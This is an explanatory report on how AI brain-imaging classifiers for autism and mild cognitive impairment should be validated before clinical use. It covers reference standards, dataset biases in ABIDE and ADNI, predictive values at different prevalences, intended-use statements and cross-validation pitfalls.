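# Validating AI brain-imaging biomarkers for autism and mild cognitive impairment before clinical use

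## How autism and mild cognitive impairment are diagnosed, and what an imaging classifier does

An imaging biomarker is a measurement from a scan that is meant to indicate a condition or its future course. Since about 2010, researchers have tried to build such biomarkers for the brain with machine learning. They give a program, called a classifier, many brain scans, each labelled with a diagnosis or an outcome, and it works out a rule for labelling new ones. Much of this work has focused on autism, a developmental condition found in about 1% of people, and mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday independence largely intact and, in some people, comes before dementia.

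Researchers often publish a classifier with an explanation map, a picture or ranking of the brain regions or connections that most influenced its output, and point out that the map agrees with earlier neuroscience. Validation means testing whether the classifier is good enough for a stated clinical purpose. It is hard to decide how much that agreement should count toward validation. This section starts with how doctors diagnose autism and mild cognitive impairment now, without a classifier.

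### Diagnosing autism

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour and developmental history. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, they rely mainly on what parents or caregivers report about the child's development and what a professional observes. The usual criteria come from the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association. A child must show persistent deficits in all three areas of social communication: back-and-forth exchange, nonverbal communication such as eye contact and gesture, and making and keeping relationships. The child must also show at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and over- or under-reaction to sounds, textures and other sensations. Two autistic children can therefore have none of these four kinds of behaviour in common,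 which is a reason for caution about any single brain signature proposed for the condition.

In the United States, an autism diagnosis usually starts with a questionnaire, because paediatricians advise screening every child at 18 and 24 months. If the result is worrying, a specialist does a longer evaluation, which may include watching the child in a structured test and questioning the parents. No blood test or other medical test can replace this evaluation, according to CDC's *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder*. An experienced professional can diagnose autism reliably by age two, but many people are diagnosed much later, some as adults.

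The reference standard for a test is the diagnosis or outcome against which researchers judge it. For an autism classifier, that standard is a clinician's judgement about behaviour. A classifier that agrees with the clinician therefore reproduces an answer the clinic already had, and researchers score any disagreement as the classifier's error, whatever the scan contains.

### Diagnosing mild cognitive impairment

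MCI is also diagnosed by clinical judgement. The work-up in the Alzheimer's Association's *Mild Cognitive Impairment (MCI)* includes a medical history, an account from a relative or friend, an assessment of daily function, short tests of memory and reasoning, a neurological examination, a check for depression, blood tests and a scan of the brain's structure. Doctors use the scan mostly to look for other explanations. An MRI or CT can reveal a tumour, a stroke or bleeding, according to Mayo Clinic's *Mild cognitive impairment (MCI)* (2024). Positron emission tomography (PET) scans and spinal fluid tests can detect amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. A positive result suggests that Alzheimer's is the cause of the impairment and raises the odds of later dementia, but it does not establish that the person is impaired or show whether dementia will follow.

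A diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment (MCI) depends a good deal on the cut-off for a low test score. *Mild cognitive impairment and neuropsychological examination* (Hessen, 2025) compares the main criteria. The dominant ones, from the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association, are based on scores 1 to 1.5 standard deviations below the norm for the person's age and education in at least one of five domains: memory, attention, language, visuospatial skill and executive function. Many memory clinics give only one test per domain, which is risky because healthy people often have a low score somewhere. If five tests were independent and the cut-off were one standard deviation, a healthy person would have a 58% chance of failing at least one. (Real tests correlate, so the true figure is lower.) A stricter rule requires two low scores in the same domain, which fewer than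 5% of healthy older adults have. Some people diagnosed with MCI under the looser rule are cognitively normal under the stricter one, and a classifier trained on their scans learns from whichever label they were given.

MCI may progress to dementia, stay stable or revert to normal cognition. Takabatake, Ohara and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors*, followed 380 cases of MCI in the Japanese town of Hisayama, where more than nine in ten older residents took part in the surveys. After five years, 31.3% had normal cognition, 26.8% still had MCI, 27.9% had dementia and 14.0% had died. About half of those under 75 had reverted, compared with 22% of those who were older. Of the people in the earlier survey group who had reverted after five years, 48% still had normal cognition five years later, and a third had MCI again.

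People with MCI seen at clinics tend to do worse than those in the general population. Among 349 hospital patients in *The predictive power of neuropsychological measures in MCI*, 3.4% had reverted to normal cognition after about three years and 37.8% had dementia. In *Subcortical gray matter volumes and 5‐year dementia risk*, dementia developed within five years in 30.7% and 36.8% of people with MCI in two clinic-based cohorts, and in 8.3% of those in a population cohort from Rotterdam. People who reach a specialist clinic tend to be more impaired to begin with, so the same diagnosis covers different levels of impairment in the two settings.

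### From scan to score

Most classifiers for these conditions use structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), resting-state functional MRI (fMRI), or both. Structural MRI gives a detailed three-dimensional picture of the brain's anatomy, in which grey matter, white matter and fluid differ in brightness. Resting-state fMRI records the whole brain every few seconds for several minutes while the person lies still with no task. It measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity.

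Both kinds of scan are usually processed before they go into a classifier. Dong, Batalle and Deprez describe the steps in a 2024 preprint, *Reproducible comparison and interpretation of machine learning classifiers to predict autism*, which a journal published in 2025 as *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*. They processed structural scans with FreeSurfer, a widely used software package that evens out the brightness of the image, removes the skull, aligns the brain with a common template and divides it into regions. FreeSurfer then reports nine measurements for each of 68 regions of the cortex, including grey matter volume, surface area and average thickness, and seven for each of 115 other regions, for a total of 1,417 numbers per person. In dementia research, the measurement that gets the most attention is the volume of the hippocampus, a structure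 important for memory.

For functional scans, the researchers correct for head movement, filter out signals that change too quickly or too slowly to be of interest, divide the brain into 200 regions and average the signal within each. They then calculate the correlation between the signals of every pair of regions, which is called functional connectivity. A correlation near 1 means that the two signals rise and fall together, and a correlation near −1 means that one rises as the other falls. The results fill a table of 200 rows and 200 columns, the connectivity matrix. The diagonal holds only each region's correlation with itself, and every other correlation appears twice, since region A with region B is the same as B with A. This leaves 200 × 199 ÷ 2, or 19,900, distinct connections.

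Dong and colleagues had 870 participants and about 23 times as many connections. With so many more connections than people, some combination will separate the two groups by chance. They therefore kept only the 4,000 most useful connections and 800 of the structural measurements before training their main models.

The classifier turns these numbers into a score. In the simplest design, it multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores of people with known labels are as close as possible to those labels. Neural networks stack many such steps, so researchers can't judge how much a given brain connection mattered from any single weight and need separate methods to produce explanation maps. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of having the condition only if the classifier is well calibrated,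 meaning that its predicted risks match the rates researchers actually observe.

A score becomes an answer only when someone chooses a threshold, above which the classifier's output counts as positive.

### Diagnosis and prognosis are different claims

Autism classifiers are usually diagnostic. They classify a person as autistic or not, and researchers can check the result immediately against a clinician's diagnosis. MCI classifiers are usually prognostic, meaning they predict, for example, whether a person will develop dementia within five years. To check that prediction, researchers must either wait five years or use old scans from people whose later outcomes are known. Researchers call a person with MCI who develops dementia within the stated period a converter.

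Whether a person with MCI counts as a converter depends on the length of follow-up. *Explainable Machine Learning with Pairwise Interactions for Predicting Conversion* reports that, of 1,042 people with MCI in the best-known Alzheimer's collection, 12% had Alzheimer's disease within one year, 32% within three and 38% within five. Roughly a quarter of the group would therefore count as stable under a one-year definition and as converters under a five-year one, with exactly the same scans. How researchers label people who die during follow-up also matters. The 14% of the Hisayama group who died would not all have had the same outcome had they lived, so counting them as "did not convert" changes what the classifier predicts.

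Some classifiers separate people who already have Alzheimer's dementia from healthy volunteers. This diagnostic task is easier than predicting which people with MCI will decline, and success at it does not show that the same classifier can make that prediction.

### Counting the errors

Traut, Heuer and colleagues, in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*, ran a public competition to predict autism diagnoses from MRI and tested the entries on scans the competitors never saw. They combined the ten best entries into one predictor and reported how it performed at two thresholds. The table applies the reported rates to 100 autistic and 100 non-autistic people.

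| Threshold | Autistic, flagged | Autistic, missed | Not autistic, flagged | Not autistic, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, for screening | 89 | 11 | 50 | 50 |
| High, for confirming | 25 | 75 | 3 | 97 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, which is 89% in the first row and 25% in the second. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, which is 50% in the first row and 97% in the second. Both rows show the same predictor at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold catches more autistic people but also raises more false alarms. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is about 70% in the first row and 61% in the second, but a clinic that wanted to confirm a diagnosis would prefer the second for its higher specificity.

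Because each threshold gives a different pair of figures, researchers often report a single number that covers all thresholds, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The combined predictor reached 0.80, so if each of the 100 autistic people were paired with each of the 100 others, the autistic person would have the higher score in about 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs. The AUC doesn't show which threshold to use. It also doesn't account for how common the condition is among the people tested, which strongly affects how far a doctor can trust a positive result.

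### ABIDE and ADNI

Large sets of labelled brain scans are expensive, and much of this research draws on two public ones.

The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) pools scans from laboratories in several countries. Its first release, in August 2012, covered 539 autistic people and 573 controls aged 7 to 64 from 17 sites, according to ABIDE's *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange I*. *Extensive Evaluation of Morphological Statistical Harmonization for Brain Age Prediction* reports that the organisers approached autism researchers they knew personally or through publications and conference talks, and included every group willing and able to share existing scans, along with controls of similar age and sex. A second collection, ABIDE II, added fuller measures of symptoms. *Enhancing studies of the connectome in autism* (Di Martino, O'Connor and colleagues, 2017) described 1,044 further datasets,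 and the NYU Data Catalog's *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange I & II* now lists 1,114.

The result is large but skewed. Across both collections, about 80% of participants are male, the median age is near 14, and 97% of those with a recorded score have an IQ above 80, so autistic people with intellectual disability are almost absent. Toddlers, the group that doctors screen, are missing. The sites also differ. In the part of ABIDE I that Dong and colleagues used, the average age ranged from 10 to 34 across sites, and five site samples had no female participants. Autistic people made up 64% of one sample and 30% of another, so a program that could identify the scanner could use that information to help predict the diagnosis.

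The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), launched in 2004, was a planned study from the start. Research centres in North America enrol older volunteers with normal cognition, MCI or dementia, and re-examine them at scheduled visits with scans and cognitive tests. This follow-up makes prognostic research possible. The 1,042 people with MCI had a median age of 73 and a median of 16 years of education, and 58% were men. They are not typical of people with MCI. *Using historical data to facilitate clinical prevention trials in Alzheimer disease* compared several cohorts and found that ADNI was one of the two whose members progressed to dementia fastest. ADNI's rate of reversion from MCI to normal cognition is also unusual. Thomas et al. (2019) cite pooled rates of 31% in community studies and 14% in clinics, and describe ADNI's one-year rate as in "stark contrast" to them.

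### The questions a classifier has to answer

Good performance on ABIDE or ADNI is therefore only a first step. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, sort the evidence for such tools into stages: technical feasibility, tests on independent groups, prospective studies in clinics, and proof that patients benefit. They add that the order is not fixed, because a regulator may authorise a product before anyone has shown that it benefits patients.

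The stages of validation address four questions in sequence. The first is whether the model measures what its makers claim or something that merely accompanies the diagnosis, such as the scanner used or the patient's age. An explanation map bears most directly on this question. The second is whether the model works at hospitals that played no part in building it. The third is whether it works in the patients it is meant for, who may be younger, more impaired or harder to diagnose than the volunteers in a research collection. The fourth is whether using it helps those patients by changing a decision for the better.

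## What clinicians need a brain scan to tell them

Those four questions can't be answered until someone specifies what the classifier is for. In stroke care, where hospitals already use such software, Zahran and colleagues point out that an alerting tool has to catch most cases, raise few false alerts and speed up treatment, while a tool that forecasts recovery has to give risks that match what happens to patients. A developer who writes only "for use in stroke" hasn't committed to meeting either set of requirements.

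Developers state a test's purpose in an intended-use statement, a few sentences that say who should be tested, at what point in their care, what the result indicates and which decision it informs. A good example is the statement for PrecivityAD2, a blood test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in August 2026. According to its maker, C2N Diagnostics, the test is for adults aged 40 or over who have signs or symptoms of cognitive impairment and are already being evaluated for Alzheimer's disease or another form of cognitive decline. Clinicians experienced in such evaluations use it alongside their own assessment to identify patients with amyloid in the brain. It is not a screening test or a stand-alone diagnosis.

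The statement does not cover a healthy 60-year-old who worries about a parent's dementia. It also does not cover forecasts, because the result concerns amyloid in the brain today. A study to support the claim would therefore need to enrol adults with symptoms, take blood, and compare the results with an amyloid PET scan or a spinal fluid test. C2N did this with 1,142 people.

A statement for a brain-scan classifier also needs to describe the scan (which kind, how long, and whether the patient is awake or sedated), since a patient who can't have the scan can't benefit from the software. It needs instructions for handling a blurred scan or a score close to the threshold. PrecivityAD2 has a category for borderline scores. In the study, 17.3% of people had a "Likely Positive" result, and about three-quarters of them had amyloid.

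### A child referred for an autism assessment

Brain scans play almost no part in diagnosing autism, and guideline bodies advise against their routine use. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, advised against routine medical investigations during autism assessments in its 2011 guideline on children and young people. In its 2012 guideline on adults, it listed neuroimaging among the tests not to use routinely for diagnosis. The American Academy of Pediatrics also advised against routine scans in its 2020 clinical report on autism. It reserved MRI for children with a particular reason to have one, such as seizures or an abnormal neurological examination, where the doctor is looking for another condition. An autism classifier would therefore add a scan to a process that usually has none, and its makers would have to show that the result is useful enough to justify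 the extra appointment.

Most published classifiers separate autistic people from typical volunteers, but clinics don't face that choice. A child comes for assessment because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem such as late speech, trouble with other children or an inability to settle. If the child is not autistic, the likely alternatives are language delay, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or anxiety. An autistic child may also have one of these conditions, since the DSM-5 allows clinicians to diagnose autism and ADHD together. Clinicians need to know which of these conditions the child has, and separating autistic from typical children covers only a small part of that.

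A classifier's specificity depends on who the people without the condition are. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise unusual brains in general, and flags 80% of autistic children and 20% of typical volunteers, but also half of children with ADHD. In a sample with equal numbers of autistic children and volunteers, 80% of its positive results are right. If children with ADHD replace the volunteers, the figure drops to 62% (80 correct flags for every 50 wrong ones), although the software and its threshold are the same.

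Research on Parkinson's disease shows the effect. In one study reviewed by Zahran and colleagues, Varghese and colleagues used smartwatch movement data and a questionnaire to recognise the disease in 469 people. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 91.2% when the comparison group was healthy, but 72.4% when it had conditions that doctors confuse with Parkinson's. The average error rate roughly tripled. There is no reason to expect a smaller drop for autism, and its overlap with ADHD is a reason to expect a larger one.

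Age is a separate obstacle, because a toddler of screening age will not lie still while awake for several minutes in a loud, narrow tube. Researchers scan small children during natural sleep, often at night, and hospitals often use sedation or an anaesthetic. Sedation carries a small risk, which is hard to justify when an experienced professional can diagnose autism by watching the child play. Sleep and sedation also change the fMRI signal, so a classifier trained on awake teenagers would be working on a different kind of data.

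In *Leveraging AI-Driven Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Early Detection and Social Function Prediction*, Gkintoni, Panagioti and colleagues reviewed 146 studies of autism and reported diagnostic accuracies of 85% to 99%, though they also call for large-scale validation studies. They consider 9 to 12 months of age a critical period and hope for detection before any behavioural signs appear. But the technique they describe as promising for early detection is electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp and needs no scanner. For infants, MRI therefore has to be judged against EEG as well as an expert's observation.

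A poor intended-use statement for autism would be "detects autism from a resting-state fMRI scan". It gives no age, no comparison group and no decision, and a developer could support it with ABIDE alone. A better one might read:

> The software is for children aged 6 to 12 when a full specialist assessment has left the team unsure whether the child is autistic. It analyses a resting-state scan, taken while the child is awake and not sedated, and estimates the probability that the team will diagnose autism after two more years of follow-up. The team uses the estimate with its own findings to decide whether to offer autism support now or reassess first. The software is not for screening, and a low estimate is not a reason to end the assessment.

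It is much harder to show that a scan can help when a child's diagnosis is in doubt. Developers would have to recruit such children, scan them, and wait two years for a reference diagnosis, because clinicians can't make a firm one on the day of the scan. But a scan that helped these children would give clinicians information they lacked, unlike one that only confirms an obvious diagnosis.

### A person with mild cognitive impairment

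Memory clinics already use brain scans routinely. NICE's 2018 dementia guideline recommended structural imaging to rule out reversible causes of decline and help identify the type of dementia, unless the diagnosis was already clear. Local services take a similar approach. *Use of Neuroimaging in NHS Borders Memory Assessment Clinic* (Stewart and Calvert, 2026) applied the standard that every patient with suspected dementia should have a documented decision about imaging, with reasons, and that most should have a scan. Software that reads scans patients have already had requires no extra appointment, which gives MCI tools a practical advantage over autism tools.

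The Hospitalist reported that a European expert panel discussed 56 statements over six rounds and agreed on a three-wave sequence of tests for memory clinics. In the first wave, doctors sort patients into 11 clinical profiles using their history, an examination, cognitive tests, blood tests and a structural scan. The profile then guides the choice of more specific biomarkers.

Cognitive testing remains the standard way to diagnose MCI. In *Diagnosis and management of subjects with mild cognitive impairment in clinical practice*, an Italian panel of 28 gave an average rating of 5.54 (median 6) to the statement that detailed neuropsychological assessment is the gold standard for diagnosing MCI. The statement that the MoCA, a brief screening test, is the gold standard for screening averaged 4.57. An MRI classifier that diagnoses MCI would therefore replace a cheap test that measures the impairment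 directly.

Patients and doctors know least about prognosis. The American Academy of Neurology's 2018 guideline on MCI advised clinicians to tell patients who asked about biomarkers that none were accepted. Amyloid tests have changed a great deal since then, but people with MCI still want to know whether they will develop dementia, and when.

"Identifies early Alzheimer's disease on MRI" is a poor statement for this group. It could mean that the software finds amyloid, that it recognises dementia, or that it predicts dementia, and each of these needs a different study. It also leaves out who should have the test. Compare:

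> The software is for adults aged 60 to 85 whom a memory clinic has diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment affecting memory, and who have had a structural MRI and an amyloid test as part of the work-up. It estimates their probability of developing dementia within three years. The specialist uses this estimate with the cognitive scores and the amyloid result to choose between a review in six months and a review in a year or more. The software is not for people whose cognitive tests are normal, and it does not identify the cause of the impairment.

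This version uses a fixed period, so "converter" means the same thing in every study. Its first sentence includes an amyloid test because patients are increasingly likely to have had one.

### The tests a new tool has to beat

PET scans and spinal fluid tests for amyloid are good enough to be the reference standard for newer tests, but both are hard to get. Since 2018, NICE has recommended spinal fluid testing to confirm Alzheimer's pathology, yet fewer than 5% of NHS dementia diagnostic services have been able to offer it, according to Dementia Researcher's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Guidance* (2026). Most patients have had to rely on a clinical assessment and a structural scan, which together match post-mortem findings only about 70% of the time.

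Blood tests have begun to fill the gap. Most measure phosphorylated tau (p-tau), a form of the protein tau whose level in the blood rises as amyloid builds up in the brain. The FDA has now cleared four, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026) and Psychiatric News' *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer's in Adults* (2026).

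| Cleared | Test | What it measures | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lumipulse G | Ratio of p-tau217 to amyloid | Detecting amyloid plaques |
| October 2025 | Elecsys pTau181 | p-tau181 | Ruling Alzheimer's out, mainly in primary care |
| 20 August 2026 | PrecivityAD2 | Ratios of amyloid and tau peptides | Ruling in or out, symptomatic adults from age 40 |
| 24 August 2026 | Elecsys pTau217 | p-tau217 | Ruling in or out, symptomatic adults from age 55 |

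The newest blood test is also the simplest to use, with one biomarker and one cut-off. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) describes it as a tool for both primary and specialist care. In a study of 2,148 people in four countries, its result matched that of an amyloid PET scan in 88% of those with cognitive impairment and 91% of those without. In its first guideline on such tests, in 2025, the Association said that a test with at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity could help specialists decide who needs further testing, and that one with at least 90% for both could replace PET or spinal fluid tests.

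MRI classifiers for Alzheimer's disease now have to compete with tests for amyloid and tau, which are part of the definition of the disease. Shrinkage of the hippocampus, which MRI can measure, appears later and can have other causes. If an MRI tool and a blood test give different results for amyloid, a doctor has little reason to prefer the MRI result.

A positive blood test does not establish that amyloid is causing an old person's memory trouble, because more than half of cognitively healthy people over 80 may have Alzheimer's pathology. In October 2026 a panel of 13 UK neurologists and old-age psychiatrists recommended p-tau217 as the blood test of choice, but only as part of a full specialist assessment, in people with measurable impairment whose doctor already suspects Alzheimer's. They advised against it for people with normal cognitive test results and, outside research, for anyone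 without symptoms. According to Dementia Researcher, two national trials of the tests in NHS clinics, ADAPT and READ-OUT, have yet to report. Doctors also know little about how well the tests perform in primary care, according to Psychiatric News.

Tests such as p-tau217 can't show when a patient with MCI will develop dementia. For a 70-year-old with a positive result, it may be two years away or ten. A scan that measures how much brain tissue the patient has lost could plausibly improve that estimate. To show that it does, the developers would have to compare predictions that include the scan with predictions based on everything else in the patient's file.

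AI analysis of a brain scan sometimes adds little to what is already in a patient's file. In a study published in August 2026, researchers used AI to estimate "brain age" from MRI scans, meaning the age at which a brain of that appearance would be typical. According to HospiMedica's *AI-Derived Brain Age from MRI Predicts Future Dementia Risk* (2026), the estimate was informative in people who complained of memory trouble but tested normally. In that group, each extra year of brain age was associated with a 9% higher relative risk of progression. In people with MCI, the estimate added little to the visual ratings that radiologists already make. Fogel and colleagues, in a dementia study included in Zahran and colleagues' review, forecast decline from routine clinical data without using a scan. On 741 ADNI records not used to build the model, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.19 points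 on the 30-point Mini-Mental State Examination.

For autism, the main alternative to a brain scan is a specialist's assessment, and the problem is the wait for one. A tool that safely shortened this wait could be useful even if it were less accurate than the specialist. That would be a different intended use, and the tool would need to be tested on children on the waiting list.

### How often a positive result is right

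Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive. A patient with a positive result wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with positive results who have the condition. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

People often confuse positive predictive value with sensitivity. C2N gives PrecivityAD2's positive predictive value as 97.6%, meaning that 97.6% of people with a positive blood test had amyloid. Psychiatric News instead described sensitivity when it reported that the test "ruled in 98%" of the people whose PET scan or spinal fluid was positive. The two figures can differ widely, and which is higher depends on how common the condition is among the people tested.

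The calculation needs only the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of the tested group that has the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of the whole group that the test flags correctly. The denominator is that share plus the share the test flags wrongly.

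The current US figure for autism prevalence comes from the CDC's monitoring network, which covered 16 sites in 2022. Global News reports it as 32.2 per 1,000 eight-year-olds, or one in 31. *CDC reports rising autism rates* (Rivera-Bonet, 2025) gives the figure for two years earlier as one in 36. Both are well above the rate of about 1% in the general population, and many more US children now receive the diagnosis than in earlier decades.

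In a group of 10,000 US eight-year-olds, 322 of whom are autistic, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 258 of the autistic children and 1,936 of the other 9,678. About 12% of those 2,194 positive results would be correct. In a specialist clinic where half the children are autistic, 80% of the same classifier's positive results would be correct.

Even a much better classifier would produce many false alarms. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 98.2%, near the top of the range that Gkintoni and colleagues report, it would flag 316 autistic children and 174 others, so only 64% of positive results would be correct.

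| Sensitivity and specificity | Share who are autistic | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 12% | 99% |
| 98.2% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| 98.2% | 3.2% | 64% | over 99.9% |

The 99% in the second row looks impressive, but a "test" that cleared every child without looking would be right 96.8% of the time.

At its high threshold, the combined predictor from the autism imaging competition flagged 25% of autistic people and 3% of the others. In a clinic where half the patients are autistic, 89% of its positive results would be correct. In the general population, only 22% would be correct, or 6% at the low threshold, which the organisers saw as the screening setting. The clinic figure would probably be lower in practice, because the 3% was measured in volunteers, whereas the clinic's non-autistic patients have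 ADHD, anxiety or delayed speech.

Recorded autism prevalence also varies widely among the CDC's sites, from 9.7 per 1,000 in Texas to 53.1 in California. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, about 4% of positive results would be correct at the Texas rate and 18% at the California rate. Much of that gap in prevalence probably reflects how thoroughly each place looks for autism. Psychiatric News' *Rising Prevalence of Autism Linked to Detection, Not True Epidemic* (2026) describes research in which cumulative incidence stayed stable across 12 birth cohorts, which suggests that better detection explains the rise in recorded cases. Where many autistic children have no diagnosis, some of a classifier's apparent false positives would be autistic children whom nobody has assessed.

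For MCI, prevalence means the share of people who will develop dementia within the stated period. *Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction* describes a model that uses cognitive tests and loss of grey matter, which its developers tested on memory-clinic patients in the UK and Singapore. Its sensitivity was 82.4% and its specificity 80.9%. At those rates, 72% of positive results would be correct in the clinic cohort, where 36.8% of people with MCI developed dementia within five years. In the Rotterdam population cohort, where 8.3% did, 28% would be correct, so nearly three in four people with a positive result would be warned of dementia that did not develop within five years.

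Negative results would be right 89% of the time in the clinic and 98% in Rotterdam. The clinic's result is the more useful one. Without any test, a doctor there could tell a patient that the chance of staying free of dementia was 63%, and a negative result raises that to 89%. In Rotterdam it goes from 92% to 98%, which would change few decisions. (Both calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the two groups, and they usually don't, because people with milder impairment are harder to classify.)

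The developer therefore can't quote a predictive value without saying which people it applies to. C2N's 97.6% applies to people who had come forward with symptoms, as its intended-use statement requires. If doctors gave the same test to everyone over 60, a far smaller share would have amyloid and the figure would fall.

### What clinicians ask for

Few of these tools have reached patients. In October 2026, members of the DEMON Network, an international group of dementia researchers, published Neuro-AIM, a consensus on what AI tools for brain scans should offer memory clinics. They had looked for existing guidance and found 18 guidelines and 12 policy or legal frameworks on AI in healthcare. According to Dementia Researcher's *AI Neuroimaging Tools for Memory Clinics* (2026), five of these applied to neuroimaging and none addressed the particular needs of memory clinics.

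*From research to clinical practice* (Clarke, Huybrechts and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and see the group's views between rounds. Sixteen people voted: six clinicians, six academic researchers and four people from industry. Fourteen completed all three rounds. The panel settled on eight statements, six with strong consensus (agreement above 70%) and two with moderate consensus (50% to 69%). The themes were purpose, quality, interactions with clinicians and memory clinics, and privacy and ethics.

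Purpose comes first in that list. Explanation has no theme of its own, though it could come under quality or dealings with clinicians. This is weak evidence, because sixteen volunteers for a panel on AI don't represent working neurologists. Only six of them were clinicians, and one of the paper's co-authors works for icometrix, which sells software of this kind. Still, the panel's priorities match those of the professional bodies in radiology.

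The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* advises hospitals to test a tool locally before using it, decide in advance what would make them stop using it, and monitor its performance. The College also runs Assess-AI, a service that compares a tool's results with radiologists' reports. This works for a bleed or a tumour, which a radiologist can see on a scan. Radiologists' reports don't state that a child is autistic or that a patient will have dementia in three years, so a hospital monitoring a classifier for autism or future dementia would have to follow up its patients and collect the diagnoses itself.

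Trust comes up often, with more than one meaning. According to RSNA's *Experts Outline Considerations to Deploy AI in Radiology* (2024), radiologists should trust the tool's design, have adequate training, and know who is accountable for the result. An explanation map isn't necessary for any of these requirements and wouldn't meet any of them by itself.

Dementia researchers have asked for explanations more directly. *Artificial intelligence for dementia research methods optimization* recommends that developers prioritise interpretable methods because this would make models more acceptable to the people who use them. It makes a separate recommendation on robustness, which is to train models on several diverse datasets. Treating the two separately leaves room for an explanation map to do harm by persuading clinicians to accept a model that fails at their hospital.

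### Accepting a tool with conditions

In September 2026 a panel of neuroradiologists and Alzheimer's clinicians, writing in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, gave conditional support to a different kind of brain-scan tool, AI that helps to find amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA) on MRI. ARIA is swelling or small bleeds in the brain that can be caused by lecanemab and donanemab, antibody drugs that slow cognitive decline in early Alzheimer's disease. Doctors give treated patients repeated MRI scans to look for ARIA, and the findings help them decide whether to continue, reduce or stop the drug. Imaging Technology News' *AI May Help Detect ARIA on MRI During Alzheimer's Therapy* (2026) reports that this monitoring could require another 7 to 8 million MRI examinations if 10% of US patients with MCI or early Alzheimer's dementia took the drugs, which is one reason for the interest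 in AI.

*From Lesion to Decision* describes a study in which 16 neuroradiologists read 199 pairs of scans, each a baseline scan and a later one from the same trial participant. With the software, their sensitivity rose from 71% to 87% for the swelling type of ARIA and from 69% to 79% for the bleeding type, but their specificity fell by 3% to 9%. If 1,000 monitoring scans included 100 with swelling, readers using the software would find 16 more of the 100 and raise perhaps 27 to 81 more false alarms among the other 900. The panel judged that trade worthwhile because a missed case can lead to another dose of a drug that is harming the patient, while a false alarm mostly leads to more checking.

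The panel's first condition was that a radiologist check the software's output against the full scan and the patient's history, and remain responsible for the diagnosis. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) lists the others in *AI 輔助阿茲海默症 MRI 異常偵測 提升患者治療安全性*: standard scanning protocols, validation at the hospital that will use the tool, training for radiologists, continuing quality audits, and participation in registries that follow treated patients. The panel also warned that the commercial products differ in FDA clearance, abilities and supporting evidence, so it did not support them all equally.

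Almost all of these conditions concern performance and responsibility. None of those in the report requires the software to explain its reasoning. The software hardly needs to for this task, because the radiologist can look at the spot it marks on the scan and check whether it is a bleed.

A radiologist can't tell from a scan whether an autism or MCI classifier is right, because the classifier's probability draws on thousands of measurements. Explanation maps, which highlight regions of the brain, don't solve this problem. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted region in an autistic child's scan will usually find normal tissue, and can say only whether earlier studies have linked that region to autism. Radiologist review protects patients when the radiologist can catch the software's mistakes. Since that isn't possible here, the evidence for these classifiers has to come from their results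 in people whose diagnosis or outcome is known.

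## Checking accuracy within the development data

Researchers usually get their first accuracy results by keeping some of the people already in their collection out of training, then counting how often the classifier labels those people correctly. This is internal validation, and most classifiers receive no further validation. Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues (2026), in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, reviewed 278 studies and found that only about 4% had tested a model on an independent cohort. An internal accuracy figure can be sound or nearly worthless, depending on details that may take up a few lines of a methods section.

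### How cross-validation works

Accuracy on the people used for training says very little about how well a classifier works, because a classifier that uses far more brain connections than there are people can separate the groups by chance. Researchers with only a few hundred people can't set many aside for testing, but cross-validation lets them use everyone for both training and testing.

In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide a dataset of, say, 100 people into five groups of 20, called folds. They train the classifier on four folds and test it on the fifth, then start again with a different fold as the test group until each person has been tested exactly once. The average of the five scores is the cross-validated accuracy. The general method is called k-fold cross-validation, where k is the number of folds. Some researchers use ten folds, and some use as many folds as there are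 people, which is called leave-one-out. Each round produces a slightly different classifier, so the average describes the training procedure rather than any single classifier. Developers normally train the final version on everyone, which leaves no one in the dataset to test it on.

Most classifiers also have settings that researchers must choose by trial, such as the number of connections to keep or the size of a network. If they try 50 settings on the five folds and publish the best average, that figure will be too high, because they chose the setting partly for how well it happened to suit the people it was tested on.

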